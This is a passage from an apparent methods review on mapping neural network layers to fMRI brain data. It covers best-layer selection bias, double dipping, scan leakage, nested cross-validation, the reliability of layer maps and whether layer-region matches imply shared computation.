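Choosing one layer for a whole region inflates the score much less than choosing one for each voxel, because the scores are averaged across voxels before the layer is chosen. Suppose a region has 1,000 voxels and the errors in different voxels have a correlation of 0.1. The standard error of the region's average score is then about 0.018 instead of 0.058, and the excess falls from 0.03 to 0.01. If the voxels' errors were independent, the excess would be about 0.001.

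Dividing by the noise ceiling magnifies the excess. For example, an excess of 0.03 in a voxel with a ceiling of 0.45 becomes 0.07. Noisy voxels have the lowest ceilings and often the flattest profiles, so they can have the most inflated scores.

The bias matters most when researchers compare networks, because a deeper network has more layers to choose from. In the table, a 49-layer network beats a 13-layer network by 0.01 at a ρ of 0.9 and by 0.03 with independent errors, although every layer of both is equally good. Published differences between language models are often about this size. Larger models usually have more layers, so the bias could make them appear more brain-like than smaller models.

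A network with more layers doesn't always have more bias. Its layers may be more alike, since each block changes the running total by less. If ρ were 0.95 in the 49-layer network and 0.9 in the 13-layer one, both would have an excess of about 0.03. The difference in bias between two real networks therefore has to be measured.

### Measuring the bias in real studies

Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026) measured this inflation in *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*. They recorded fMRI from 170 people thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a kite. They then used representational similarity analysis to compare the recordings with 24 language models of 270 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model's score was the highest score of any of its layers, divided by a noise ceiling.

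In the default mode network, larger models tended to have higher scores (correlation 0.55). But layer count and parameter count were correlated at 0.94, so larger models might have scored higher because they had more layers from which to pick the best. To find out, Ismayilzada and colleagues divided the participants into five groups, chose each model's best layer using four of the groups and scored that layer on the fifth. They did this for each group in turn, repeated the process with 20 different divisions and averaged the results.

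Scores fell by a median of 0.13, or 33%. The fall tended to be smaller in models with more layers (correlation −0.48), and the correlation between model size and score hardly changed, at 0.56. So selection bias doesn't explain why the larger models scored higher in this study.

How far the score fell depended mostly on whether the model had a real peak across its layers. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the largest models, fell only from 0.565 to 0.557. The smallest, Gemma-3-270M, fell from 0.278 to 0.011, so almost all of its apparent match with the brain was luck. The two-layer calculation predicts this pattern because the smaller models' layers were closer to equally bad, even though there were fewer of them to choose from.

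A drop of a third is large when the layer is chosen once per model rather than once per voxel. The data were probably very noisy, since each person saw only about 23 objects per task, which gives 253 pairs to compare. Some bias may also remain, because the held-out participants saw objects from the same set of 46. A layer that happened to suit those objects would keep its advantage, so the check shows only that the scores hold for new people.

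Pepino and colleagues, who compared 36 audio models with the auditory cortex, found much less bias. For their similarity analysis, they chose each model's layer in two ways. The simpler way was to average each layer's scores over participants and take the highest. The other was to divide the 165 sounds into five groups and choose the layer for each group using only the other four. The differences were minimal, so they reported the simpler version. For most models, the same layer scored highest across groups of sounds and across participants, which suggests that the peaks were real.

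That result applies to choosing one layer per model, based on an average over people. It doesn't show that choosing a layer for every voxel on the test data would be equally harmless. For their voxel regressions, Pepino and colleagues chose both the layer and the ridge penalty by nested cross-validation, and they don't report what the scores would have been without it.

Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) chose the best layer using the same held-out scores that they reported. They acknowledge this and call the peak scores "slightly optimistic". Their study, *Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models*, used recordings from 32 people playing video games. The models were language models that also take in images, some with extra training in operating software.

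Choosing the best layer on the test data seems to inflate the main result only slightly. The vision-language model's average score over the whole cortex was 0.047, with a standard error of 0.005, compared with 0.013 for an older game-playing agent called EMPA. EMPA supplied only eight numbers and had no layers to choose from, so it had one score, while the 28-block vision-language model had up to 29. Even if the errors were independent across layers, picking the highest of 29 scores with a standard error of 0.005 would add only about 0.01, far less than the difference of 0.034.

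Oota and colleagues also compared the models with EMPA at five layers spread through each network, after correcting for the similarity between successive scans. The vision-language model scored between 0.030 and 0.033 at these layers, and EMPA scored 0.024. The difference was significant at every layer, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which layer they chose.

### Circular analysis

Choosing a layer and scoring it on the same data is circular analysis, or double dipping, which Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) define in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* as using one dataset both to select something and to analyse what was selected. They warn that it distorts the reported results and invalidates significance tests unless the results are inherently independent of the selection. The best layer's score is not independent, because the same score is used to select the layer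 and then reported as the result.

This concern first arose about choosing voxels. A simulation on the website of the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, models a region that responds equally to conditions A and B. If a researcher selects voxels that respond more to A than to another condition, D, and then compares A with B in the same data, A seems to produce a stronger response than B (p < 0.01). This happens because noise that raised the response to A helped some voxels get selected. Selecting the voxels using independent data removes the false difference.

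Double dipping was common at the time. The journalist Sharon Begley reports in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer* that Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in one year, and found it in 57 of them (42%).

Encoding studies can use the same test data to select both layers and voxels and then to score them. If researchers keep only the voxels where some layer scored above a threshold, and then average those scores, the threshold adds its own upward bias. Suppose a network predicts nothing, and the voxels' scores are scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.06. The voxels above 0.05 would still average about 0.08.

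Averaging only the scores above a threshold can greatly raise the average. In the gameplay study, DDQN, a second game-playing agent, had an average score of 0.005 over the whole cortex and 0.094 over the points where its score was above 0.05. Some of those points may really follow the agent's features, but the threshold guarantees an average above 0.05. Oota and colleagues treat the average over the whole cortex as their main result and use the thresholds only as additional checks.

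### Leakage through shuffled scans

Selection bias is easy to confuse with leakage, in which information about the test data gets into the training data. In fMRI, leakage happens when researchers shuffle individual scans into training and test sets, so that the training set contains scans taken close in time to the test scans.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues measured the effect in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, mainly with two fMRI experiments in which people read passages of three or four sentences. The scanner took one image per sentence. Splitting the data by shuffled sentences instead of holding out whole passages nearly reversed the ranking of GPT-2 XL's layers. The layers' scores under the two splits had a correlation of −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other.

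They also built features with no language content. These features give each passage its own pattern of numbers, unrelated to those of other passages, and make nearby sentences within a passage similar. With shuffled sentences, the features beat GPT-2 XL in both experiments and accounted for about 82% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other. In a third dataset, where people listened to stories, the features explained about 100 times as much variance as GPT-2 XL. With whole stories held out, GPT-2 XL did no better than chance on this dataset.

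Selection bias arises only when researchers choose between layers, but leakage can raise the score of even a single layer picked in advance. Leakage also doesn't shrink as the recordings get longer, because every test scan still has neighbours in the training set. It can systematically raise some layers' scores more than others, which is how it reversed the layer profiles in the passage experiments.

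Nested cross-validation avoids choosing the layer on the test data, but if the scans are shuffled, information still leaks because the training set includes scans taken just before or after those in the outer test set. Holding out whole stories prevents this leak, but the score is still inflated if researchers report the highest test score among the layers.

Feghhi and colleagues still chose GPT-2 XL's best layer on the test data after they switched to whole passages. They chose one layer for all the language voxels in each experiment, which limits the bias. Any remaining bias inflates GPT-2 XL's score, which works against their argument that simple features, such as sentence length and fixed word vectors, explain most of what GPT-2 XL does.

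Another of their steps involves many more choices. For each voxel, they chose the combination of simple features that best predicted the test data, so that voxels weren't penalised when an extra feature made predictions worse. In the first experiment, this raised the average share of variance explained from 0.027 to 0.035. Some of the increase must be real, since voxels differ in which features they respond to, but some is probably selection bias. They applied the same step with and without GPT-2 XL, so much of the bias should cancel when the two results are compared.

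### How to avoid the bias

The most thorough remedy is nested cross-validation, which uses all the data for scoring without ever scoring a layer on data that helped to choose it:

1. Divide the recordings into, say, five parts, keeping each story or scanner run whole.
2. Set one part aside. Cross-validate every layer within the other four, and choose the layer and ridge penalty that predict best there.
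3. Refit the chosen layer on all four parts and predict the part set aside.
4. Repeat until each part has been set aside once, then calculate the score from all the predictions.

The chosen layer can differ from one part of the data to the next, so the final score measures the whole procedure of choosing and fitting a layer rather than any particular layer. Researchers who want one layer for a map can choose it using all the data and report the nested score alongside it. That score is still a fair estimate if the procedure sometimes selects the wrong layer, because it includes the resulting loss in prediction accuracy.

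The main drawback of nested cross-validation is the computation it requires. With the data split into K parts and C options to compare, Tsamardinos and colleagues count K²C + K + 1 fits, including those for the final model, compared with KC + 1 for ordinary cross-validation. For five parts and 49 layers, that is 1,231 fits per voxel instead of 246, before trying different penalties.

One proposed method takes less computation because it needs no new fits. Researchers save every layer's predictions for the held-out data and draw a random sample from them with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the data points. They choose the best layer on the sample, score it on the points left out, and average the results over a few hundred samples. For fMRI, they would need to draw long blocks of scans instead of single scans, or neighbouring scans would end up in both the sample and the points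 left out.

With plenty of data, a separate selection set is simpler. A researcher with 95 training stories could fit every layer on 85 of them, choose each voxel's layer on the other ten, and use the test stories only once, to score the chosen layers. Güçlü and van Gerven did something similar in their early study of vision and scored the chosen layers on separate photographs. Setting data aside for selection leaves less for fitting or scoring.

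Researchers can also choose the layer using other people's data, as Ismayilzada and colleagues did. This works well for regions, which they can identify in everyone, but less well for single voxels, which don't correspond exactly between brains. If everyone heard the same story, researchers should also choose the layer using a different story from the one they test on, because a layer can score well by chance due to the particular story as well as the noise in one person's brain.

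Choosing one layer before seeing the test data removes the bias. But a rule such as "use the layer halfway through" may be unfair to some networks. Hong and colleagues found that the best layer sits relatively earlier in larger language models, so the halfway layer could be near the best layer in a small model and well past it in a large one. Choosing each network's layer on an earlier dataset would make the comparison fairer.

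The last option is to report the score of every layer, with its uncertainty. Readers can then see whether a network has a clear peak or many nearly equal layers, and whether it beats another network at most depths or only at the layer where it scores highest. That highest score is still inflated by chance on average, so it shouldn't be quoted as the network's score.

These precautions make little difference when the test set is large, the layers' predictions are nearly identical or one layer predicts much better than the rest. With 3,000 independent test points, 13 equally good layers and ρ at 0.9, the excess is about 0.01. That is 2% of the score for a region at 0.50, but half the score for a region at 0.02. Averaging the responses to repeated playings of a test story also helps, because it raises the true correlation while leaving the excess about the same size, so the excess becomes a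 smaller share of the score.

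## How reliable is the map of best layers?

Nested cross-validation gives a fair score for the chosen layer, but the choice can still be wrong. When two layers predict a voxel almost equally well, noise can determine which one scores higher and so which colour the voxel gets on the map. These mistakes largely cancel out when researchers look for a broad trend across thousands of voxels, but systematic errors don't. If some regions have weaker signals than others, or if the analysis is biased towards some layers, the map can show a gradient that doesn't exist in the cortex.

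### When 0.001 decides the colour

In the earlier worked example, the flat voxel got the colour of layer 2 because that layer beat layer 3 by just 0.001. Suppose the scores in that example are exactly right, and researchers test the same regressions on new stories with 250 independent scans. Each score then has a standard error of about 0.063. If the errors of any two layers have a correlation of 0.99, the difference between their scores has a standard error of

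0.063 × √(2 × (1 − 0.99)) ≈ 0.009,

which is nine times layer 2's lead. Layer 2 would win again only about 30% of the time, not much better than the 20% for a random pick among five layers. The same calculation works for the other two voxels in the example.

| Voxel | Best layer | Lead over the runner-up | Chance of winning again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory | 1 | 0.010 | 87% |
| Frontal | 3 | 0.005 | 71% |
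| Flat | 2 | 0.001 | 30% |

When the auditory and frontal voxels do change colour, they almost always move to the next layer. The flat voxel could get any of the five colours. Real maps are probably less stable than this, because a layer that scores best by luck also tends to have an exaggerated lead.

Dupré la Tour, Lu and colleagues (2021) call this winner-take-all mapping "non-robust" in *A Finer Mapping of Convolutional Neural Network Layers to the Visual Cortex*. Consecutive layers of a convolutional network are strongly correlated and predict about equally well, so the best layer often leads by only a small margin.

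### How noise creates a false gradient

A voxel that doesn't respond to the stimulus still gets a best layer. If each of the L layers is equally likely to win, the average best layer of many such voxels is (L + 1)/2, the middle of the network. Now suppose that a share p of a region's voxels contain no usable signal, and that the average best layer of the rest is k̄. The region's average is then

(1 − p) × k̄ + p × (L + 1)/2.

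When two regions respond to the same information and both match layer 4 of a 24-layer network, the one with more noisy voxels can look almost five layers deeper. If 5% of a region's voxels are pure noise, its average best layer is 4.4. If 60% are pure noise, the average is 9.1.

Signal quality can easily fall from early to higher visual regions, the same path that researchers want to study. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, used recordings of three people who each saw 720 pictures of objects once. To estimate reliability, Leutenegger measured how differently each person's brain responded to each pair of pictures, then correlated these differences with the average for the other two people. The correlation was 0.051 in V1, 0.024 in V2 and about 0.02 in two higher visual regions. Some of that fall may be due to real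 differences between people, but weaker signals in higher regions could produce a false gradient.

Noise can pull a region's average best layer towards the middle of the network but not past it. It therefore can't fully explain Güçlü and van Gerven's result for the lateral occipital complex, where the average was slightly past the midpoint. For regions best predicted by late layers, noise also pulls the average back towards the input, which can hide a real gradient.

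In a language model, an average best layer near the middle is hard to interpret, because noise can produce it but middle layers also predict many voxels best. A histogram of the best layers can help, because a real preference produces a cluster in the middle, while noise spreads them across the network.

The best layers of noise voxels needn't be spread evenly across the network, though. Neighbouring layers make similar predictions, so a noise voxel's scores change gradually from layer to layer. If each change is random and independent of the others, the first and last layers of a 24-layer network each score highest about 12% of the time, and the two middle layers about 3% each. Patches of very early and very late best layers in a poorly measured region may therefore be noise.

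### Layers don't compete on equal terms

Layers differ in ways unrelated to the brain, such as size, that still affect their scores. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine image networks with fMRI recordings of 24 people looking at 62 pictures. The networks' layers represented each picture with anywhere from 1,000 to more than a million numbers. A regression overfits more easily when it has more inputs, so a large early layer may score lower than a smaller late one even if both contain the information that a voxel responds to.

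Storrs and colleagues reduced every layer to 100 components, the directions in which its output varied most across 3,020 other photographs. This may put early layers at a disadvantage, because an early layer may need far more than 100 components to describe where all the edges in a picture are.

The scale of each unit's output also affects the comparison between layers. Ridge regression penalises the square of each weight, so a unit with outputs ten times as large needs a weight only a tenth as large for the same effect, and incurs a hundredth of the penalty. Al-Tahan and colleagues used regressions of this kind, in which units that vary more contribute more to the prediction. Dividing each unit's output by its standard deviation removes this advantage and can change which layer predicts best.

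Multiplying every number in a layer by c has the same effect as dividing the penalty λ by c². This scaling makes no difference if researchers choose λ separately for each layer from a wide enough range. If they use one λ for all layers, they penalise the layers with small numbers more heavily. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, add that the best λ also depends on how many features there are, how they are correlated and how well they predict.

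Some noise corrections can also change which layer scores best. Dividing all of a voxel's scores by the same noise ceiling preserves their order, but Al-Tahan and colleagues also corrected for the reliability of the predictions, which differs between layers. Suppose two layers score 0.30 and 0.29, and their predictions have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. Dividing each score by the square root of its reliability gives 0.316 and 0.324, so the second layer scores higher after correction.

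The choice of similarity measure also matters. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) cites earlier work in which different measures ranked the same models differently. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) reports that representational similarity analysis was among the best measures at recovering the order of the ventral visual regions from comparisons between them. Measures that fit a mapping from one region to another did worse as the mapping became more flexible, presumably because a flexible mapping can compensate for real differences. A flexible regression might understate the differences between a network's layers in the same way.

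### A result that depended on normalisation

How researchers prepare brain data can even affect whether training appears to make a network more brain-like. In *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, Truzzi and Cusack (2020) argued that a network's architecture contributes more to its match with the brain than its learned weights do. Leutenegger went further in a study of 720 pictures, finding that an untrained network matched V1 better than a trained one did. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (November 2026), Leutenegger traced this result to a normalisation choice and withdrew the conclusion.

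The main network in both studies is small, with three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. One version was trained to sort 8,000 tiny pictures into ten categories, and the other kept its random weights. Leutenegger made five copies of each and compared their first layers with V1 using similarity analysis. The new study used the same 720 pictures from the THINGS dataset, plus 515 photographs that all eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset had seen.

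Voxels have different average responses, so researchers often subtract each voxel's average and divide by its standard deviation. In the original study, Leutenegger calculated these values across all of a person's sessions. But each person saw all 720 pictures in a single session, and that session's averages differed from the overall averages. Subtracting the overall averages therefore left the same residual pattern in the response to every picture.

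The table gives the untrained network's match with V1 minus the trained network's, so a positive number means that the untrained network did better.

| Voxel normalisation | THINGS | Natural Scenes Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Across all sessions | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| Within each session | +0.005 | −0.012 |

Normalising across sessions worked in the Natural Scenes Dataset because people saw the photographs over 30 sessions, so no single session's average remained in every response.

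The residual pattern matters because this analysis measures the difference between two responses as 1 minus their correlation. If every response contains the same large component, any two pictures that evoke it strongly seem similar, whatever they show, so the comparison mostly reflects how strongly V1 responds to each picture. A common component also dominated the untrained network's outputs, more than it did the trained network's, and this raised the untrained network's match with V1. Yet the untrained network was hardly better than the trained one at matching the strength of V1's responses. When Leutenegger removed the effect of response strength from both the brain data and the networks, the untrained network's lead in the unnormalised Natural Scenes data fell from 0.116 to −0.009.

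Leutenegger predicted the lead in those data before downloading them, which makes the explanation more convincing than one found afterwards. But 24 of the study's 88 predictions failed. Another analysis of THINGS, which measured the straight-line distance between responses instead of their correlation, still favoured the untrained network, and Leutenegger cannot explain why.

The study also varied the distance measure and the scaling of both the voxels and the network's units, which made 28 distinct analyses per dataset. In THINGS, five clearly favoured the untrained network, nine clearly favoured the trained one and 14 were inconclusive. In the Natural Scenes Dataset with its standard normalisation, none clearly favoured the untrained network and 13 favoured the trained one.

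Encoding models performed better with the trained network in both datasets, including in all eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. These models avoid this particular problem because the regression fits a constant for each voxel, which absorbs any pattern common to all pictures.

Encoding scores depended on how much spatial detail Leutenegger kept. When the first layer's output was averaged over the whole picture, the trained network's median score in V1 was 0.064 in the THINGS data. Averaging separately within each square of an 8 × 8 grid raised it to 0.088. A V1 voxel responds to a small part of the picture, and averaging over the whole picture discards information about that part. Late layers probably lose less because their units already respond to much of the picture, so heavy averaging could shift V1's best layer deeper.

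Leutenegger fixed the layer in advance, so the study doesn't show that normalisation changes the best layer. But normalisation could easily change it in a similarity analysis if a common component dominates some layers more than others, just as one dominated one version of this network more than the other.

### Fitting all the layers together

Several methods replace the contest between layers with a combination of them. Dupré la Tour, Lu and colleagues fit one regression to all the layers, using a method called banded ridge regression. Each layer k has its own weights wₖ and its own penalty λₖ:

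ŵ₁, …, ŵ_L = arg min ‖y − Σₖ Xₖwₖ‖² + Σₖ λₖ‖wₖ‖².

Cross-validation chooses a penalty for each layer. If a layer adds nothing to the prediction, its penalty can become so large that its weights shrink almost to zero, which effectively removes it from the model. Ordinary ridge regression uses one penalty for all the layers, so it can't drop a redundant layer in this way.

To place a voxel on the map, Dupré la Tour and colleagues split the explained variance between the layers. If ŷₖ is the part of the prediction that comes from layer k, and ŷ is the whole prediction, the layer's share is

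R²ₖ = Σₜ ŷₖ(t) × (2y(t) − ŷ(t)) / Σₜ y(t)².

Here y is the recorded signal with its average subtracted, and the shares add up to the total R². Dupré la Tour and colleagues set negative shares to zero, rescale the rest to add up to 1, and use them as weights to average the layer numbers. A voxel with 60% of its explained variance from layer 2 and 40% from layer 3 gets the value 2.4.

The test used seven layers of AlexNet and 73,211 voxels from one person who watched short film clips. The banded model predicted better than either the best single layer or ordinary ridge regression fitted to all seven layers. Its average layer number for each voxel also changed more smoothly across the cortex than the best layer did. Ordinary ridge regression spread the variance over all seven layers, which biased its averages towards the middle layers.

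Banded ridge regression assumes that the layers differ enough for cross-validation to distinguish them. If two layers are identical, it can use either or both and predict equally well, so the split between them may depend on minor details such as where the search for penalties starts. Neighbouring transformer layers can be nearly identical.

Stacked regression keeps the separate regression for each layer and combines the predictions. For each voxel, it finds weights αₖ that minimise

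‖y − Σₖ αₖŷₖ‖², with αₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ αₖ = 1,

using predictions for training data left out of the first fits. *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps* compares this with ordinary best-layer maps for AlexNet and the Natural Scenes Dataset. The ordinary maps were grainy, with scattered voxels in high-level visual cortex matched to the first two layers. Colouring each voxel by its largest weight gave much smoother maps, even though the method fits every voxel separately. The second-largest weight usually belonged to an adjacent layer.

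The map's smoothness is encouraging but weak evidence of accuracy, because neighbouring voxels share noise as well as signal. The rule that the weights add up to 1 can also be wrong. Suppose a voxel's signal is a + b + c, one layer predicts a + b and another predicts b + c. The stacked prediction is then α₁a + b + α₂c, which can't include both a and c at full strength.

In *Brain Decodes Deep Nets*, Yang, Gee and Shi (2024) learn a soft selection of layers for each voxel, which is a set of weights over all the layers that add up to 1. The model converts each layer's features to a common format, then averages them using these weights. A small network calculates the weights from the voxel's position in the brain, so nearby voxels get similar weights. This helps with noisy voxels but can blur a sharp border between regions. Because the method assumes that the cortex changes gradually, a smooth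 map from it is not evidence of gradual change.

With this method, the layers of larger networks didn't always match the visual regions in a clearer order. For the 12-layer version of DINOv2, a fitted line rose from a relative depth of 0.50 in V1 to 0.91 in a region that responds to bodies. For the 40-layer version, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.92. Noise can't explain the 0.76 in V1, because that depth is well past the middle of the network. Raugel and colleagues found that the first layers of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, tended to predict V1 best in the same dataset, so the difference could come from either the model or the method.

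Storrs and colleagues combined layers in a similarity analysis. They fitted non-negative weights to the 100 components of each layer, then to the layers themselves, and tested the result on people and pictures left out of the fit. This approach assumes that a network has the right features in the wrong proportions. Early layers got larger weights for V1 than for the inferior temporal cortex. After fitting, all nine networks matched the inferior temporal cortex about equally well, although they had between 8 and 201 layers.

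### Unique variance and the centre of mass

Researchers can also ask what a layer adds to all the others. Its unique variance is

Uₖ = R²(all layers) − R²(all layers except k).

This assumes that adding a layer never makes the predictions worse, but it can when data are limited and the regression overfits. Even with plenty of data, unique variance can be misleading, because the layer that predicts a voxel best may have almost none if similar layers carry much of the same information. Splitting the variance completely into unique and shared parts requires a regression for every combination of layers, or 127 regressions for seven layers and about 17 million for 24.

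Structured variance partitioning simplifies the problem by using the order of the layers. Researchers add layers, starting from the first, until the model reaches 95% of the R² it has with all of them. They then do the same backwards from the last layer, and the two stopping points give a range of layers. For AlexNet, the range was layers 1 to 3 for V1, 6 and 7 for the body-selective region, and 4 to 7 for the parahippocampal place area. A best-layer map would reduce each of these ranges to a single colour. The 95% cutoff is arbitrary, so researchers should check whether the ranges hold up at other values.

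The cheapest alternative needs no new regressions. The centre of mass of a layer profile is the average layer number, weighted by encoding score:

Σₖ k × rₖ / Σₖ rₖ.

In the worked example, the centre of mass is 2.7 for the auditory voxel, 3.1 for the frontal one and 3.0 for the flat one. If layer 5's score in the flat voxel rose by 0.004, the best layer would change from layer 2 to layer 5, but the centre of mass would move only from 2.99 to 3.00.

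However, a flat profile always has its centre of mass in the middle, so a region with many flat profiles will still appear to match deeper layers than a well-measured sensory region does. The method therefore makes the estimates for single voxels more stable without removing the false gradient. It also assumes that the scores are positive.

### What to check on a map

A best-layer map should come with a second map showing how much better each voxel's best layer predicts its activity than the second-best layer does, and how uncertain that difference is. Researchers can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole stories or long blocks of scans. They should report every layer that is best in a fair share of the samples, because reporting only the most frequent one can hide a near-tie, as it might have in the three-language study.

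Researchers can also split the recordings into two halves with different stories or pictures and make a map from each. If the maps were pure noise, with each of 24 layers equally likely to be best, a voxel's best layers in the two halves would differ by about eight layers on average. If the measured average difference is one or two layers, the map is reliable enough to show broad trends.

Agreement between people is a stronger test for whole regions. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports which layer worked best for using a person's EEG to identify the picture they were looking at. For some networks, the best layer was highly consistent between people. For several large vision transformers, it varied, but only among nearby middle layers. Yang, Gee and Shi found larger differences in fMRI. In one of their three participants, the layer selection in early visual cortex was much less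 certain than in the other two.

Researchers should leave out voxels with too little signal, because their best layers may only reflect noise, and should measure that signal without using the layers' scores. Leutenegger did this for the encoding models by keeping only voxels that responded consistently to 100 other pictures, each shown 12 times. The remaining voxels can still be noisier in some regions than in others, which could create a false gradient. A direct test is to add noise to the V1 recordings until they are as unreliable as those from a higher region, then repeat the analysis. If V1's best layers then match the higher region's, signal quality could explain the original difference.

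A null map shows how orderly the map of best layers could look by chance. To make one, researchers can shuffle the layer labels many times, using the same new order for every voxel, and recalculate the gradient each time. This preserves the similarities between neighbouring voxels but, as with the lag-layer correlations, loses those between neighbouring layers. Researchers can preserve both kinds of similarity by shuffling long blocks of the brain recording and repeating the whole analysis, which also shows which layers tend to score highest when there is nothing to predict.

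Researchers can also test the method on data with a known answer. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) describes tests that replace the brain with a neural network and score several candidate networks, including the true source, on how well they match it. With a similarity measure called CKA, the true source scored highest for the networks tested, and identification was more reliable when the analysis included all the units of the target layer. Researchers could test the choice of layer in the same way by building artificial voxels from layer 8, adding as much noise as the real recordings contain and counting how often the analysis picks layer 8. If it usually picks layer 12 instead, a real voxel coloured as layer 12 may belong several layers earlier.

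## Does a matching layer mean the brain does the same computation?

A best-layer map, however reliable, shows only which layer best predicts each region. It is tempting to infer much more: because the layers match the regions in order, the network and the brain must carry out the same computations in the same sequence. That inference needs three assumptions:

- If a region did correspond to a particular layer, the analysis would find that layer.
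- A layer that predicts a region well does the same job in the network as the region does in the brain.
- A model that computed in a different sequence would predict the brain less well.

Researchers have tested all three, mostly in vision, and each has failed at least one test.

### The case for a shared sequence

Good evidence supports the inference. In both convolutional networks and vision transformers, early layers best match V1 and later layers best match higher visual regions. Deeper layers also tend to match later brain responses. *Cortical network responses map onto data-driven features that capture visual semantics* extends part of the pattern to film fragments, with later layers fitting occipitotemporal, parietal and frontal regions better. AlexNet's brain hierarchy score fell almost to zero when its weights were random, so the network's design alone doesn't produce the order.

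Some of the best support comes from an experiment that used a network to control neurons. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) linked the part of a network that matched V4 to individual recording sites in macaque V4, then generated artificial images to make chosen sites fire as strongly as possible, as Grujičić and Illari describe in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*. According to Pham and colleagues, the sites fired 39% above their highest rate for natural images. An accidental correlation would probably not have held for images so unlike ordinary photographs. But the experiment didn't test what the neurons contribute to recognising an object, and success with one layer doesn't show that another would have failed.

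The match is also less complete in higher visual regions. Pham and colleagues review a comparison of 14 network designs in which the lower layers of several networks fully captured the representations in lower visual regions, but no network fully captured the higher regions' representations of real objects.

How persuasive the order is depends on how often it would appear without a shared sequence. By Bayes' rule,

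odds after = odds before × P(order | same sequence) / P(order | different sequence).

Suppose that if the brain and the network share a sequence of computations, the network's layers will always match the brain's regions in order. If that order would appear only 5% of the time without a shared sequence, finding it multiplies the odds of a shared sequence by 20. If it would appear 60% of the time, the odds rise by a factor of only about 1.7. These percentages are invented, but they show why researchers need to know what else could produce the order.

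### Replacing a layer with brain activity

Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, proposed a stricter test than prediction. If a layer corresponds to a region, the rest of the network should still recognise the picture when activity recorded from that region replaces the layer's own activity.

They used VGG-16, a convolutional network, which they retrained on pictures of 64 × 64 pixels. For each region and layer, they fitted a linear map W from the region's activity b(x) to the layer's output hₖ(x) for the same picture x, by minimising the squared error

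‖hₖ(x) − Wb(x)‖².

For a new picture, they fed the translated brain activity into the remaining layers, fₖ, which turned it into a probability for each category:

p(x) = fₖ(Wb(x)).

The network never received the new picture itself, only the brain's response to it.

Two of their three datasets were fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs. One used 1,916 pictures from 958 categories, and the other used 1,200 pictures from 150 categories. In both, the network recognised new pictures best when brain activity replaced a late layer, whichever region the activity came from, even V1, which encoding models usually match to early layers.

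The third dataset came from electrodes in V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of two macaques. The monkeys saw 3,200 pictures of objects that didn't fit the network's categories, so Sexton and Love couldn't count correct answers. They instead measured how much the probabilities the network produced from brain activity differed from those it produced from the picture. Activity from both regions again worked best in late layers. A standard analysis of the same recordings gave the usual order, with V4 matching earlier layers than IT, so the recordings weren't unusual.

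### Shared variance and usable information

These results are compatible because the two methods measure different things. An encoding model scores well if it explains much of the variance in a region's activity, whether or not that variance is useful for recognising objects. The substitution test measures only information that the rest of the network can use to reach the right answer.

Suppose 90% of the variance in a V1 voxel follows the edges in a picture, 10% follows the kind of object, and the two are unrelated. If an early layer contains only the edges and a late layer only the kind of object, then without noise their encoding scores are √0.9, or 0.95, and √0.1, or 0.32, so the early layer clearly predicts the voxel better. But other V1 voxels mix the two signals in different proportions, so a linear map across many voxels can cancel much of the edge signal and keep the object signal.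 If the map feeds that signal into a late layer, the network can classify the object. To succeed with an early layer, the map would have to recreate the edges accurately enough for all the later layers to work.

The recordings may not contain enough information for that. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters, so for a picture of this size it outputs 64 × 64 × 64, or 262,144, numbers. To check whether early layers have an unfair disadvantage, Sexton and Love replaced the brain activity with a 1,200-number summary of each picture's pixels, and the earliest layers then did best. So a thousand or so inputs can be enough to drive an early layer, but the pixel summaries had no measurement noise, while fMRI recordings have a lot.

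They also added random noise to the network's layers and found that later layers tended to remove it. But a linear map's errors aren't random in the same way. If V1 voxels blur the fine detail in a picture, the map will blur the whole reconstructed layer, and later layers may not be able to repair the blur.

Sexton and Love reply that nobody should claim a region matches a layer unless the recordings are good enough to drive that layer. This is a reasonable standard for accepting a match, but when V1 recordings fail to drive an early layer, the cause could be the quality of the recordings rather than a lack of correspondence. The results are better evidence that V1 activity contains some information about objects than that V1 works like a late layer.

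### Does the information come from feedback?

Sexton and Love think that V1 and V4 get their information about objects from higher regions. On this account, the first wave of signals travelling forward represents mostly simple features. IT then identifies the object and sends that information back to V1 and V4, although most of their activity still follows simple features.

They tested this in the macaques with Granger causality, which measures whether one region's past activity helps predict another's present activity beyond what the second region's own past predicts. They divided the recordings into 10-millisecond steps. When they compared the number of spikes, V4 predicted IT first. When they compared how well each region could drive a late layer of the network, IT predicted V4 first. In both cases, each region later helped predict the other.

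Feedback should produce this result, but Granger causality shows prediction, not cause. If one region's measurements are less noisy than another's, the less noisy region can appear to lead even when it doesn't. IT may well give a cleaner reading of an object's category than V4, which could produce the same result without feedback. The macaque dataset also had no V1 recordings. The evidence that late layers best predict V1 comes only from fMRI, which is too slow to separate the first wave of signals from what follows.

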